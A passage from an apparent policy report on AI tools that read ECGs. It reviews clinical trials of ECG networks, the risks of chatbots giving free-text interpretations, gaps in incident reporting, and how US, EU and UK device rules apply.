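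Supporters of these tools can reply that the fair comparison is with the same nurse or resident working alone, since that person has to act on the ECG anyway, and that people who read ECGs poorly have the most to gain. GE HealthCare's *When—and where—can ECG algorithms help humans?*, citing research by Dr. Kashou, reports that computer interpretation improved accuracy by 16.1% among nurses and 10% among cardiology fellows. GE sells such software, but the pattern agrees with the Brno results, where a correct label brought the other fellows up to the cardiology fellows' level.

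The reply is right about the comparison, so the software shouldn't have to match a cardiologist before a clinic without one may use it. But the reply doesn't show that having a clinician involved makes the tool safe. Average gains can hide dangerous losses, as in the worked example, and the meaning of "without help" depends on the setting. A nurse in a remote clinic may have no other reading of the ECG, while an emergency resident can often ask a senior colleague. If a confident paragraph from the tool makes asking seem unnecessary, the fair comparison is with the resident and the colleague together.

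## Trials and observation in patient care

The readers in those experiments worked on archived tracings or invented cases, so none of their mistakes reached a patient. Trials in patient care also show whether busy clinicians act on a program's output and whether their patients do better as a result. Researchers have run several randomised trials of task-specific ECG networks, mostly with favourable results.

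### Finding weak hearts

The ejection fraction is the share of blood in the left ventricle that the heart pumps out with each beat. A low value may cause no symptoms for years, but treatment can slow the decline. An echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart) measures the ejection fraction directly, and a neural network can use an ECG to identify patients who probably have a low value.

Yao and colleagues (2021) tested such a network in the EAGLE trial, reported in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*. They randomised 120 primary care teams from 45 clinics or hospitals either to receive the network's results or to give usual care. The trial covered 22,641 adults without known heart failure. Clinicians got an email only when a result was positive. It suggested an echocardiogram, and according to *Provider Perspectives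 on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, reminders followed if the clinician neither ordered one nor gave a reason. Within 90 days, 2.1% of patients whose teams received results were newly diagnosed with a low ejection fraction (50% or less), compared with 1.6% under usual care, or about one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients.

Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tried a similar alert on hospital wards in Taiwan, for patients treated by non-cardiologists. They divided patients between the groups by medical record number, and the alert appeared on the doctor's screen. The table gives results with the alert first, then without it. Some of the percentages for flagged patients combine figures published separately.

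| | EAGLE (primary care, 90 days) | Ward trial (30 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 22,641 | 13,631 |
| New diagnoses of low ejection fraction | 2.1% / 1.6% | 1.5% / 1.1% |
| Patients the network flagged | 6% / 6% | 9.2% / 8.6% |
| Flagged patients who had an echocardiogram | 50% / 38% | 37% / 43% |
| Low ejection fraction among those flagged and scanned | 39% / 38% | 34% / 20% |

In EAGLE, scans of flagged patients found disease at the same rate in both groups, so the extra diagnoses came from scanning more of these patients. In Tsai and colleagues' study on hospital wards, doctors who saw the alert scanned a smaller share of flagged patients than doctors who did not, yet found more disease. Advice from cardiologists may explain this. Doctors consulted a cardiologist for 29.3% of flagged patients with the alert and 23.5% without it, but the researchers chose this comparison only after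 looking at the data.

In the EAGLE trial, about 60% of the scans that followed an alert showed no low ejection fraction, rising to 66% on the wards. The review *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* reports a positive predictive value of 71.1% for EAGLE. That would require about 244 diagnoses among the 343 patients scanned, but the trial's own percentages imply about 135. The review also lists a study of 7,645 outpatients, among whom the condition was rarer. Only 5% to 7% of the flagged patients in that study had an ejection fraction of 35% or less.

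Neither trial shows that the extra diagnoses helped patients, and *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* notes that neither was designed to. On the wards, 4.3% of patients died within 30 days with the alert and 4.5% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* models the long-term benefit of EAGLE's alerts but takes the effect of treatment from other trials.

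### An alert with mortality as its outcome

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested a network that predicts death. Their trial in Taiwan involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, and they randomised the patients individually. When a patient's risk score exceeded that of 95% of the reference population, the physician received a warning with the network's report. About 10% of emergency patients and inpatients crossed that threshold.

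Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the control group had died, a difference of about one death per 140 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83 (confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), so the true benefit could be close to zero. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, found no other randomised trial that reported a mortality benefit as its primary outcome.

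Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully know how the alert reduced deaths, though the more intensive care that flagged patients received may explain it. Cardiac deaths among flagged patients, a secondary outcome, fell by more than 90%, from 2.4% to 0.2%, which seems too large a drop. Each group had roughly 800 flagged patients, so about 19 died in one group and two in the other, few enough that chance could have exaggerated the effect. Several of the researchers may profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system adopt the algorithm.

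False alarms are harder to count here than in EAGLE. About 290 patients died in the whole alert group, so at least 60% of the warnings were for patients who survived, but some of them may have survived because of the warning.

The physicians also had no way to check the prediction against the tracing. In an example from the review, a heat map for predicted mortality highlights the QRS complex, but a doctor can't tell from this why the patient is at risk. An alert that nobody can verify may therefore still help, at least when the response is to examine the patient more closely, which does little harm if the alert is wrong.

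A wrong alert can do more harm when it leads a clinician to prescribe a drug. The review lists a randomised trial of atrial fibrillation alerts for 520 flagged patients under the care of non-cardiologists. New diagnoses rose from 36.0% to 47.8%, and new prescriptions for anticoagulants rose from 12.0% to 23.3%. The trial's main outcomes were diagnoses, prescriptions, scans and referrals, not strokes or bleeding, so they do not show whether patients benefited.

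### Heart attacks in the emergency department

In the ARISE trial, also from Taiwan, a network alerted the on-duty cardiologist when an ECG suggested a STEMI. The median time from arrival to reopening the artery fell from 96 minutes to 82, below the 90-minute American target. The comparison included only 67 patients with the alert and 65 without. The review attributes the result partly to few false alarms, as 89.5% of alerts were correct, compared with 12.9% for the existing automated system. However, its table of diagnostic results gives 62.0% for the same trial, and the review doesn't explain the difference. The alerts went to specialists who could judge the tracing themselves.

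*Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Busan, South Korea, followed 1,524 patients through 2024. On alternate days, emergency doctors saw the output of ECG Buddy, the commercial network. On the other days, the software ran in the background, and doctors could see its output only after recording their own reading. Running software on current patients while hiding its output is called silent mode, and it lets researchers compare a program with clinicians on ordinary patients without influencing care.

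ECG Buddy had a sensitivity of 96.7% for STEMI, compared with 68.3% for the doctors, and a specificity of 75.9%, compared with 84.5%. Among 100 patients without a STEMI, it would raise about 24 false alarms and the doctors about 16. ECG Buddy's specificity was 97.1% on the Pakistani images described earlier, so a hospital relying on that figure would have expected about three false alarms instead of 24.

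Patients had their arteries reopened after an average of 40 minutes on days when doctors saw the output, compared with 47 minutes on days when they did not. The difference was larger for patients with atypical symptoms such as dizziness or upper abdominal discomfort, at 42 minutes compared with 57. About 17% of patients died in hospital in both groups. The study was not randomised, but Choi and colleagues adjusted for the time of day, the weekday and the month. One weakness is that the reference standard was experts' reading of the tracing rather than angiography. The paper also describes the expert panel inconsistently, once as two physicians with a third to settle disagreements and once as five emergency specialists with a cardiologist.

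There is no comparable result yet for blocked arteries without classic ST elevation. Queen of Hearts found 23 of 24 blockages in Akar and colleagues' small retrospective comparison. But *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* (2026) reports that Queen of Hearts found only 52% of the 467 blockages among 24,511 patients who came to Swedish emergency departments with chest pain. The study excluded patients whom ambulance crews had taken straight to a coronary care unit, who probably had the most obvious ECGs. Queen of Hearts still did much better than the STEMI criteria, which found 23% of the blockages. About half of its alarms were correct, compared with 17% for the criteria. But it missed more than 200 blockages, and a doctor who took a negative result as proof of an open artery would have triaged some of those patients incorrectly.

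DIFOCCULT-3, in Turkey, is the trial most likely to show whether finding these blockages earlier saves lives. *A Diagnostic Paradigm Shift in Acute Myocardial Infarction* describes its design. The researchers are comparing an approach based on the STEMI criteria with one that looks for a blocked artery by any available means, in 6,000 patients. They assign treatment by a modified form of cluster randomisation, and doctors know which approach they are using. *Bifascicular Block Associated With Myocardial Infarction* gives the main outcome as death or readmission within a year and reports that the investigators expected one-year results in 2026. No final results appear to have been published by early December.

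Powerful Medical, which makes Queen of Hearts, announced in October 2025 that early data showed treatment "up to five hours faster" in the AI-assisted group, which describes the largest gain rather than the typical one. Even a clear final result would not isolate the software's contribution, because the new approach also includes clinical judgement, blood tests and heart imaging. A second trial comes closer to isolating it. According to the trial's entry on Syfrah, a website that reproduces trial registrations, researchers plan to randomise individual patients who don't meet the STEMI criteria and measure how soon they are treated and how much heart muscle they lose.

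### Free text has no such trials

There appear to be no published prospective studies, whether randomised, silent-mode or observational, of a language model giving free-text ECG interpretations in patient care. The systematic review that covered the mortality trial includes only one language-model trial of diagnosis, Goh and colleagues' experiment, which used written cases. So nobody yet knows how often clinicians change a patient's treatment after asking a chatbot about an ECG, or how often the change is a mistake.

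### How the tools already reach clinicians

Clinicians can use these tools without waiting for a trial. Soubh and colleagues showed that the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude accept ECG images, so a family doctor with an account and a phone can upload one. The hospital does not have to install anything and may never know that the doctor used the tool.

Task-specific networks have also become available on phones and through search services. Queen of Hearts is a smartphone app, and *FDA clears AI to spot hidden heart attacks* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American device regulator, has authorised it. EchoNext estimates from an ECG whether a patient has structural heart disease, such as a failing ventricle or a diseased valve. Its maker, Pathway Labs, announced in June 2026 that it had FDA clearance and would be available through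 OpenEvidence, a medical search engine and chatbot. NewYork-Presbyterian, the hospital system where researchers developed EchoNext, states that clinicians can now use it on OpenEvidence free of charge. Columbia University's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval* reports that EchoNext became available on OpenEvidence first.

OpenEvidence gives EchoNext a very large audience that includes many non-specialists. Fierce Healthcare, a trade publication, reported in July 2026 that OpenEvidence had 915,000 verified American users, including nurses and physician assistants. In December, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reported that the company was offering to connect its service to hospitals' electronic records for free.

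This arrangement puts EchoNext's fixed results and the chatbot's prose on the same platform. If a nurse practitioner gets a positive result from EchoNext and asks the chatbot what to do next, EchoNext's accuracy is not evidence that the chatbot's reply is accurate. Users may easily miss this when both appear under the same name.

### Why wrong advice seldom becomes an incident report

The FDA's public MAUDE database collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions linked to medical devices. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain events, and clinicians and patients can report others voluntarily. The system works better for visible failures, such as a pacemaker battery running out early, than for misleading AI-written ECG interpretations, which leave much less evidence.

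Suppose a family doctor photographs an ECG, and the chatbot describes the rhythm correctly but leaves out a QTc of 510 ms. The doctor prescribes an antibiotic that lengthens the QTc further, and three days later the patient collapses at home with a fast ventricular rhythm. Before anyone could report this as a chatbot incident, someone would have to suspect the antibiotic, find the earlier ECG and remeasure the QTc. They would also have to learn that the doctor had consulted a chatbot, even though the conversation is in the doctor's private account and not in the patient's record, and think of a general-purpose chatbot as a medical device. An investigator who obtained the chatbot's answer would find no false statements in it, because the error was an omission. Submitting the ECG again might produce a different answer, perhaps one that includes the QTc.

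A doctor who misses a diagnosis after consulting a chatbot has little reason to report it, especially if the employer doesn't allow ECGs to be uploaded. Interpretations printed by ECG machines are easier to investigate. Lindow and colleagues could count the false labels of atrial fibrillation in Sweden because the labels were on file with the tracings, all of which the researchers reread. Without such records, a low number of reports about a chatbot isn't evidence that it makes few dangerous errors. Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't give an error rate, because the number of ECGs that clinicians have submitted is unknown.

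Published cases have the opposite bias, because striking successes are easier to publish than embarrassing mistakes. Medical Economics describes a case from June 2026 in which EchoNext detected undiagnosed heart failure in a patient who later received a heart transplant. Pathway Labs calls this the first transplant attributable to disease detection by AI. *Bifascicular Block Associated With Myocardial Infarction* describes a heart attack in which the Queen of Hearts app confirmed a blocked artery. Such cases show that the software can help a particular patient, but readers can't weigh them against harms that nobody recorded.

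### What carries over to free text

Clinicians in the trials acted on ECG software, despite a common concern that they would ignore it. The review cites earlier research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of computer alerts. But primary care teams in EAGLE ordered more scans for flagged patients, and non-cardiologists in the atrial fibrillation trial prescribed anticoagulants almost twice as often. A written interpretation could plausibly influence care as much, which is good if it is accurate, but an invented finding of atrial fibrillation could change prescriptions just as easily.

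The benefits are harder to transfer to a chatbot, because the researchers tested a complete procedure each time. In EAGLE, the procedure consisted of a fixed threshold, a standard email and a suggested echocardiogram, which also corrected the network's errors. A chatbot has no fixed threshold and may recommend a scan for one patient and a drug or discharge for another. Its design does not guarantee that patients get a safe test before they are treated on its advice.

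Most of the trials also tested the effect of alarms, not reassurance. About 94% of EAGLE's patients had a negative result, which stayed in the record and triggered no email. A language model writes something about every ECG, and for most patients it will write that little is wrong. The danger is that an emergency resident will believe this about a patient with a blocked artery. The ward trial gives only weak evidence on the effect of negative results. Among patients whom the network rated low risk, new diagnoses did not fall significantly in the group whose doctors could see its reports, but the confidence interval for the hazard ratio was wide (0.67 to 2.16).

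Other hospitals can also re-measure the error rate of a network with one output. Researchers did this in Sweden and found that Queen of Hearts missed nearly half of the blockages. A model that writes free text would need a separate error rate for every finding it might mention, and trials are an expensive way to measure them. Tsai and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 6,032 patients in each group to test the effect on a single diagnosis.

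A supporter of free text could answer that patients care about outcomes, not the accuracy of each sentence. The mortality trial did not require anyone to list the ways the network might be wrong or to know how the alert worked. Researchers could likewise randomise patients to care with or without a chatbot's interpretation and count the deaths. This is a good argument, and such a trial would be far more informative than another test on stored ECGs.

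But it would leave rare, serious errors undetected. If a written interpretation caused one avoidable death in every 2,000 patients, an alert group of 8,000 would have four such deaths. Lin and colleagues' alert group had about 290 deaths, and chance could easily move that number by 17 in either direction. The result would also apply only to the model and instructions tested, and the company behind a public chatbot could replace the model before the 90-day follow-up ended.

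## What device law requires of software that reads ECGs

A company that sells a medical device has to state what the product does, produce evidence for that claim and report serious incidents. It usually also has to go back to the regulator before making a significant change. These duties would address several weaknesses of chatbots that read ECGs, including models that change without notice and harms that nobody records. But they apply only to medical devices. In the United States, the European Union and Britain, whether a product counts as one depends mainly on its intended use, which covers what the manufacturer means it to do, who will use it and for which patients.

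### When decision support counts as a device

American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some of the software that helps clinicians make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. To qualify, software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from a system that takes measurements from the body.
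2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It gives a health care professional recommendations, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads an ECG doesn't meet the exemption's criterion on images and signals. FDA considers ECG leads and their electronics to be a signal acquisition system, and the waveform and QRS complexes to be patterns. Software that uses them to detect the heart rate, an arrhythmia or a structural abnormality doesn't qualify for the exemption. All eight items of a full ECG reading come from the waveform, so adding explanations, citations or advice to consult a cardiologist won't make the software qualify.

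FDA has no separate rule against language models. An FDA official explained at a town hall in March that a function built on a language model may meet the criterion on independent review if it gives the professional enough information (*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026, transcript). That could help a chatbot that answers questions about guidelines, but not one that reads ECGs, because software has to meet all four criteria.

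The statute itself excludes signals from the exemption, so FDA could not remove that exclusion when it revised its guidance in January 2026. The main change was to software that offers a single recommendation. FDA previously expected a list of options, but it now won't enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes the revision as a more expansive reading of the exemption, while the law firm Covington sees no fundamental shift. Covington's description fits ECG software better, because FDA still oversees software that establishes a diagnosis from waveform data.

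In one of FDA's radiology examples, software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a diagnosis does not need FDA review, provided that a professional finalises the summary, but software that also analyses the image does. By the same logic, a language model could probably turn a cardiologist's overread into readable prose without FDA review. A model that took the same findings from the tracing would need authorisation, even though a family doctor might not be able to tell the two reports apart.

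### Users who cannot review the advice

FDA's definition of a health care professional includes nurses, physician assistants, technologists and any other licensed, registered or certified practitioner, so a tool for nurses starts in the same legal position as one for cardiologists. The user's skill matters only under the criterion on independent review. FDA recommends that the intended user be able to understand the basis for each recommendation. In its examples of exempt software, FDA assumes that users have enough time and training to assess the evidence.

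In FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions also fails this criterion, because automation bias increases when users have no time to weigh other information. One example is software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. According to the town hall, use in acute care does not automatically disqualify a product. Meeting the criterion depends on whether the professional has time to consider the reasons for the advice.

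These conditions suit a pharmacist checking a drug interaction much better than a resident deciding whether to call for angiography. A resident who can't judge ST segments can't review a claim about them, even if the software explains it clearly. FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing, but its officials said in March they had no specific recommendations on which tests would show independent review. A developer could therefore make every recommended disclosure without finding out whether nurses notice wrong advice.

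### Photographs, printed text and general-purpose models

If a company sells clinics a chatbot that reads photographed ECGs, the photograph makes no legal difference. FDA treats any picture acquired for a medical purpose as a medical image, and even a picture taken for another reason if software analyses it for a medical purpose. The photographed page also still shows the waveform, and *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by the consultancy Innolitics, includes the agency's example of software that looks for atrial fibrillation in the waveform from an FDA-cleared machine. That software is a device too, so the machine's clearance doesn't extend to a program that reads its output.

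Software that receives only the words on the printout is harder to classify. FDA accepts an ECG report as medical information when a professional has noted atrial fibrillation on it. It generally also accepts results from other devices, if the software uses those results as the devices' labelling directs. If an ECG machine's labelling requires a physician to confirm the printout, software that acts on an unconfirmed printout may not meet this condition. Even when the input is acceptable, the software's regulatory status depends on what it does with that input, as FDA's examples show.

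| What the software does | Status |
|---|---|
| Takes a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation from the report of a Holter monitor (a portable ECG recorder) and ranks treatment options | Meets the criterion on recommendations, so it can be exempt |
| Combines ST elevation stated in an ECG report with blood tests to identify a possible heart attack | Device, because it gives a specific diagnosis for an urgent decision |
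| Analyses five successive intervals between beats from a Holter recording | Device, because the intervals form a pattern |
| Warns of low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug | Can be exempt |

A tool that warns about certain antibiotics after a nurse types in "QTc 510 ms" resembles the potassium example and might qualify, but it would not qualify if it measured the QTc from the tracing.

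An exempt text tool can still mislead clinicians, because it relies on the ECG machine's reading, which may be wrong. If it were given one of the false atrial fibrillation labels from the Swedish primary care centres, it could produce a ranked list of anticoagulants that followed the guidelines perfectly and still recommend the wrong treatment.

The law is least settled for general-purpose models whose terms of use disclaim medical purposes. Software that doesn't qualify for the exemption is a device only if its maker intends a medical use. Under US regulations, FDA can infer that intent from advertising, company representatives' statements and the product's design, so a disclaimer isn't conclusive. A company that advertised ECG reading to nurses could hardly rely on terms of use that forbid it. Its case would be much stronger if it sold the model for general use and never mentioned ECGs,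 since otherwise any general tool that doctors find useful might become a medical device.

Critics can reply that a chatbot that produces a full ECG report on request plainly has that function, regardless of its terms. FDA has not resolved the matter. Covington notes that the guidance does not address AI and that FDA has not explained how it will regulate chatbots for clinicians.

As a result, two products built on the same model can have different legal status. If one nurse uploads an ECG to an app sold for reading ECGs and another uploads it to a general chatbot, both may receive the same wrong interpretation, but the app needed FDA authorisation and the chatbot may not have. The app's developer can't rely on the model supplier's disclaimer, because the developer's own marketing states a medical use.

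### How a device reaches the American market

FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) and class III (high risk). All of them must meet general controls, which include registration, quality management and reporting of adverse events. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices and has most often placed them in class II. FDA uses this class when general controls alone are not enough but it knows enough to write special controls, as it explains in an order on an unrelated product (FDA, 2026). Special controls are requirements for one type of device, such as a particular test or warning.

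Most AI devices have reached the market through a 510(k) notification. The manufacturer names a similar device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and shows that the new one is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance. The manufacturer generally doesn't have to run a trial showing that patients benefit.

A new kind of device has no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can make a De Novo request. FDA then assesses the device directly and, if it grants the request, creates a new device type with its own special controls. Later manufacturers can use that device as a predicate, as FDA (2026) sets out in another order. Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

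All these routes assess a product at one point in time. A significant change generally requires another submission, unless FDA has already accepted a plan that describes the change and how the manufacturer will test it. These rules suit a fixed ECG network better than a chatbot whose maker may replace the model several times a year. Even a narrow 510(k) can take months. RegDataLab's *510(k) K252360* shows that FDA received Anumana's application for an ECG tool in July 2025 and cleared it eight months later.

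### What a narrow ECG tool has to prove

The clearest American standard for ECG software comes from FDA's decision on Viz HCM, a program that looks for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. FDA granted the program's De Novo request in August 2023 and created a device type for it, cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software (21 CFR 870.2380). FDA defines this type as software that identifies a single condition from non-invasive measurements, as a basis for further testing. The definition excludes software that gives diagnostic-quality output or is meant to detect arrhythmias.

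The table sets the main special controls beside the evidence for Viz HCM, from the decision summary in Innolitics' *DEN230003 · Viz. Ai, Inc.*

| Special control | Evidence for Viz HCM |
|---|---|
| Test on representative patients from at least three geographically diverse sites that supplied no training data | 3,196 ECGs from three hospitals, two in the Boston area and one in Salem, Massachusetts |
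| Report results by site, demographic group and recording equipment | Sensitivity of 73.9%, 70.1% and 57.5% at the three sites; 61.2% in women and 75.0% in men |
| Assess whether intended users could misinterpret the output in their normal setting | 16 users in two scenarios, with no use errors |
| Label the device with its limits, including a warning that a negative result does not rule out follow-up | Not for patients with pacemakers; not for ruling out the disease |

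The controls also require the manufacturer to describe how it checks signal quality and what happens to the output when hardware or a user fails. Meeting them would require answers to many of the questions that remain unanswered in tests of chatbots. But FDA applied the controls leniently here, since hospitals in Boston and Salem are geographically diverse only in a narrow sense. Sensitivity fell most at the hospital outside Boston.

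Overall sensitivity was 68.4%, so Viz HCM missed 92 of the 291 patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. Specificity was 99.1%. At the prevalence that FDA used, two people in a thousand, the positive predictive value was 13.7%. Among 10,000 adults, the program would correctly flag about 14 of the 20 who had the disease and wrongly flag about 86 who didn't.

FDA accepted so many false alarms because the next step is routine follow-up testing, which carries little risk. Its argument on missed cases is weaker, because the summary states that the specificity is high enough to address the risk of false negatives, but specificity concerns false positives. The labelling offers better protection by warning clinicians not to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance.

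The usability test involved cardiologists, not the non-specialists who might benefit most. FDA judged this adequate because non-cardiologists would probably be more inclined to refer a flagged patient for further tests, which is what the device is for. That reasoning holds for an alert with one safe response, but not for a written interpretation, because a non-specialist inclined to follow the software might wrongly start an anticoagulant, withhold a drug or send a patient home.

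A free-text ECG reader doesn't fit the device type in 21 CFR 870.2380. It covers many conditions instead of one, it would have to report arrhythmias such as atrial fibrillation to be of much use, and its sentences read as diagnoses. Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380* lists 12 devices under seven product codes. Apart from the original code for Viz HCM, each code has one target: coronary artery disease, reduced ejection fraction, pulmonary hypertension, risk of atrial fibrillation, hypertension or cardiac amyloidosis (protein deposits in the heart). According to FDA's *Product Classification*, the output for coronary artery disease is its presence, absence or likelihood.

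The classification for this device type had applied since 3 August 2023, but news coverage in September 2026 presented it as a new set of rules after a Federal Register order formalised it. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) lists the order under 10 September, and *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* (Blankenship, 2026) gives its effective date as 11 September. The order did not create a route for free-text output.

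### What two recent authorisations allow

Tempus ECG-PH checks ECGs for signs of pulmonary hypertension, which is high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Tempus announced its 510(k) clearance in August 2026, and the terms that Hodson (2026) reports are narrow. The software is for resting 12-lead ECGs recorded at a healthcare facility, from patients aged 40 or over who have breathlessness, fatigue, chest pain or swelling and no known history of the disease. Clinicians should not use it on paced rhythms, to monitor a patient over time or as a stand-alone diagnostic test. It gives one of two answers, which the clinician has to interpret alongside the original ECG, the symptoms and other tests.

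These limits make the claim testable because an evaluator knows which patients to recruit, which ECGs to exclude and what threshold to check the answers against (an average pressure above 20 mmHg in the pulmonary artery). A chatbot asked to "interpret this ECG" has no such limits on age, symptoms, paced rhythms or diagnoses.

Powerful Medical (2026) announced the De Novo authorisation of Queen of Hearts in September and described it as FDA's first for an AI ECG product that detects acute heart attacks needing urgent review by a cardiologist. MedIndexer's *Powerful Medical's AI heart attack detection model secures FDA approval* (2026) describes the product's targets as STEMI and equivalent patterns, which are other ECG signs of an acutely blocked artery. Because the authorisation came through De Novo, later products of the same type can cite Queen of Hearts as a predicate.

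The tool's likely users are similar to the clinicians who might ask a chatbot to read an ECG. In an earlier announcement, Powerful Medical described equipping "physicians and allied providers" in places without immediate access to a specialist. That description is not an authorised indication, so a hospital that wants to give the tool to paramedics should check whether the American labelling includes them and which patients it excludes.

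Unlike a chatbot's report, the program's positive result also serves to bring in a cardiologist, who can look at the tracing and reject a false alarm. A negative result is much less useful, because the program missed blockages in the Swedish emergency departments. The authorisation covers no other finding on the ECG.

### No precedent for free text

No FDA-authorised device appears to write free-text ECG interpretations. The closest are the rule-based programs in ECG machines, such as GE's 12SL, a version of which the FDA cleared in February 2015. These programs print only stock phrases.

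A developer might propose 12SL as the predicate for a language model, since both interpret 12-lead ECGs. The intended use could match, but the model's new technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A model that can invent findings, omit the QTc or answer differently on a second run would probably raise such questions. A De Novo request therefore looks more realistic, and FDA would have to decide which special controls could cover an open-ended list of statements.

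In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported that FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, which produces new text or images. In September, the trade press similarly reported that no marketed device used generative AI in a regulated way. FDA's clearance of UpDoc, an insulin tool that combines a conversational model with rules set by a physician, seems to contradict these reports.

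The disagreement is probably about which part of the product counts as the regulated function. If the physician's rules determine the insulin dose and the model only conducts the conversation, UpDoc contains generative AI that doesn't make the medical decision. A device can also be cleared before it goes on sale, so a statement about marketed devices may not cover every cleared one.

UpDoc's clearance shows that FDA can clear a product that includes a conversational model. It also suggests a design for ECGs, in which a validated network decides whether atrial fibrillation is present and a language model explains the result. Testers would still have to check that the language model never altered or contradicted the network's result. But the clearance doesn't show that FDA would accept a model that reads a tracing and chooses which findings to report. The possible statements about an ECG can't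 be listed and checked in advance the way rules for adjusting insulin can.

In March 2026, FDA gave a breakthrough designation to RecovryAI's generative AI application for patients. The designation speeds up review but does not authorise sale. FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee has also held two meetings on generative AI devices. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

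### Europe and Britain

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the purpose the manufacturer states in its labelling, instructions and promotional material. As in the United States, a general-purpose chatbot with no medical claims can therefore fall outside device law. Once software qualifies as a device, Rule 11 sets its class according to the harm that a decision based on its information could cause.

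| Possible result of the decision | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration in health | III |
| Serious deterioration in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Other diagnostic or treatment decisions | IIa |

PMcardio, the platform that includes Queen of Hearts, has a CE mark (the sign of conformity with European rules) as a class IIb device, according to Powerful Medical. Under European guidance on Rule 11, the class depends on both how serious the condition is and how directly the software determines care. Even for a critical condition, a program that guides the next step can be class IIb, while one that makes the diagnosis is class III. The manufacturer of a free-text reader that might report any finding, including a blocked artery, would have difficulty arguing for class IIa. From class IIa upwards, a notified body (an independent organisation) has to assess the manufacturer's evidence.

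European rules also require the manufacturer to tell users what the product is for. Powerful Medical's *Instructions for Use (IFU) for PMcardio 2.9* (2023) has separate sections on indications, exclusions, intended users and patients, and ECG formats that the program can't read. A nurse who uploads an ECG to a general chatbot has no such document.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. Manufacturers will have to manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of their data, keep logs, and demonstrate accuracy and robustness. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it and remain aware of automation bias. Hospitals and other deployers will have to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is the European duty most relevant to non-specialists,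 because it would be hard to argue that a clinician who can't read an ST segment is competent to oversee software that does.

These duties are not yet in force for medical devices. The act as adopted in 2024 set them to start on 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay that could extend to August 2028. Separate duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. They cover matters such as technical documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, systemic risk, but they don't require a provider to show that its model reads ECGs accurately.

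Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), said in 2023 that a language model is likely to be a medical device if its developer adapts it for a medical purpose or claims that people can use it for one. A general-purpose model with no such claims is unlikely to be a device. Britain also accepts many products with a European CE mark, and Powerful Medical states that PMcardio's certification covers both markets.

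The MHRA's position leaves the same gap as American law. A start-up that sells an ECG chatbot to British family doctors would need to meet device requirements, but a doctor who uploads an ECG to a general-purpose model may be using a product that no device regulator has assessed for that task.

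## The evidence to require before deployment

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026, is the agency's most detailed account so far of how it might test devices that generate text. The paper is not guidance or policy, and FDA states that it does not set out what evidence the agency will expect in applications or settle whether the agency has the legal power to carry out the paper's ideas. Formal guidance could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In the meantime, developers and hospitals can use the paper's structure to decide what to require of an ECG tool.

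### Two ECG tools on FDA's risk grid

FDA would place each function of a device on a grid. One axis is what the function does, ranging from giving information that doesn't direct action, to giving information that does, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other axis is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the agency's examples. Two of them involve only giving information, but suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department carries a lot.

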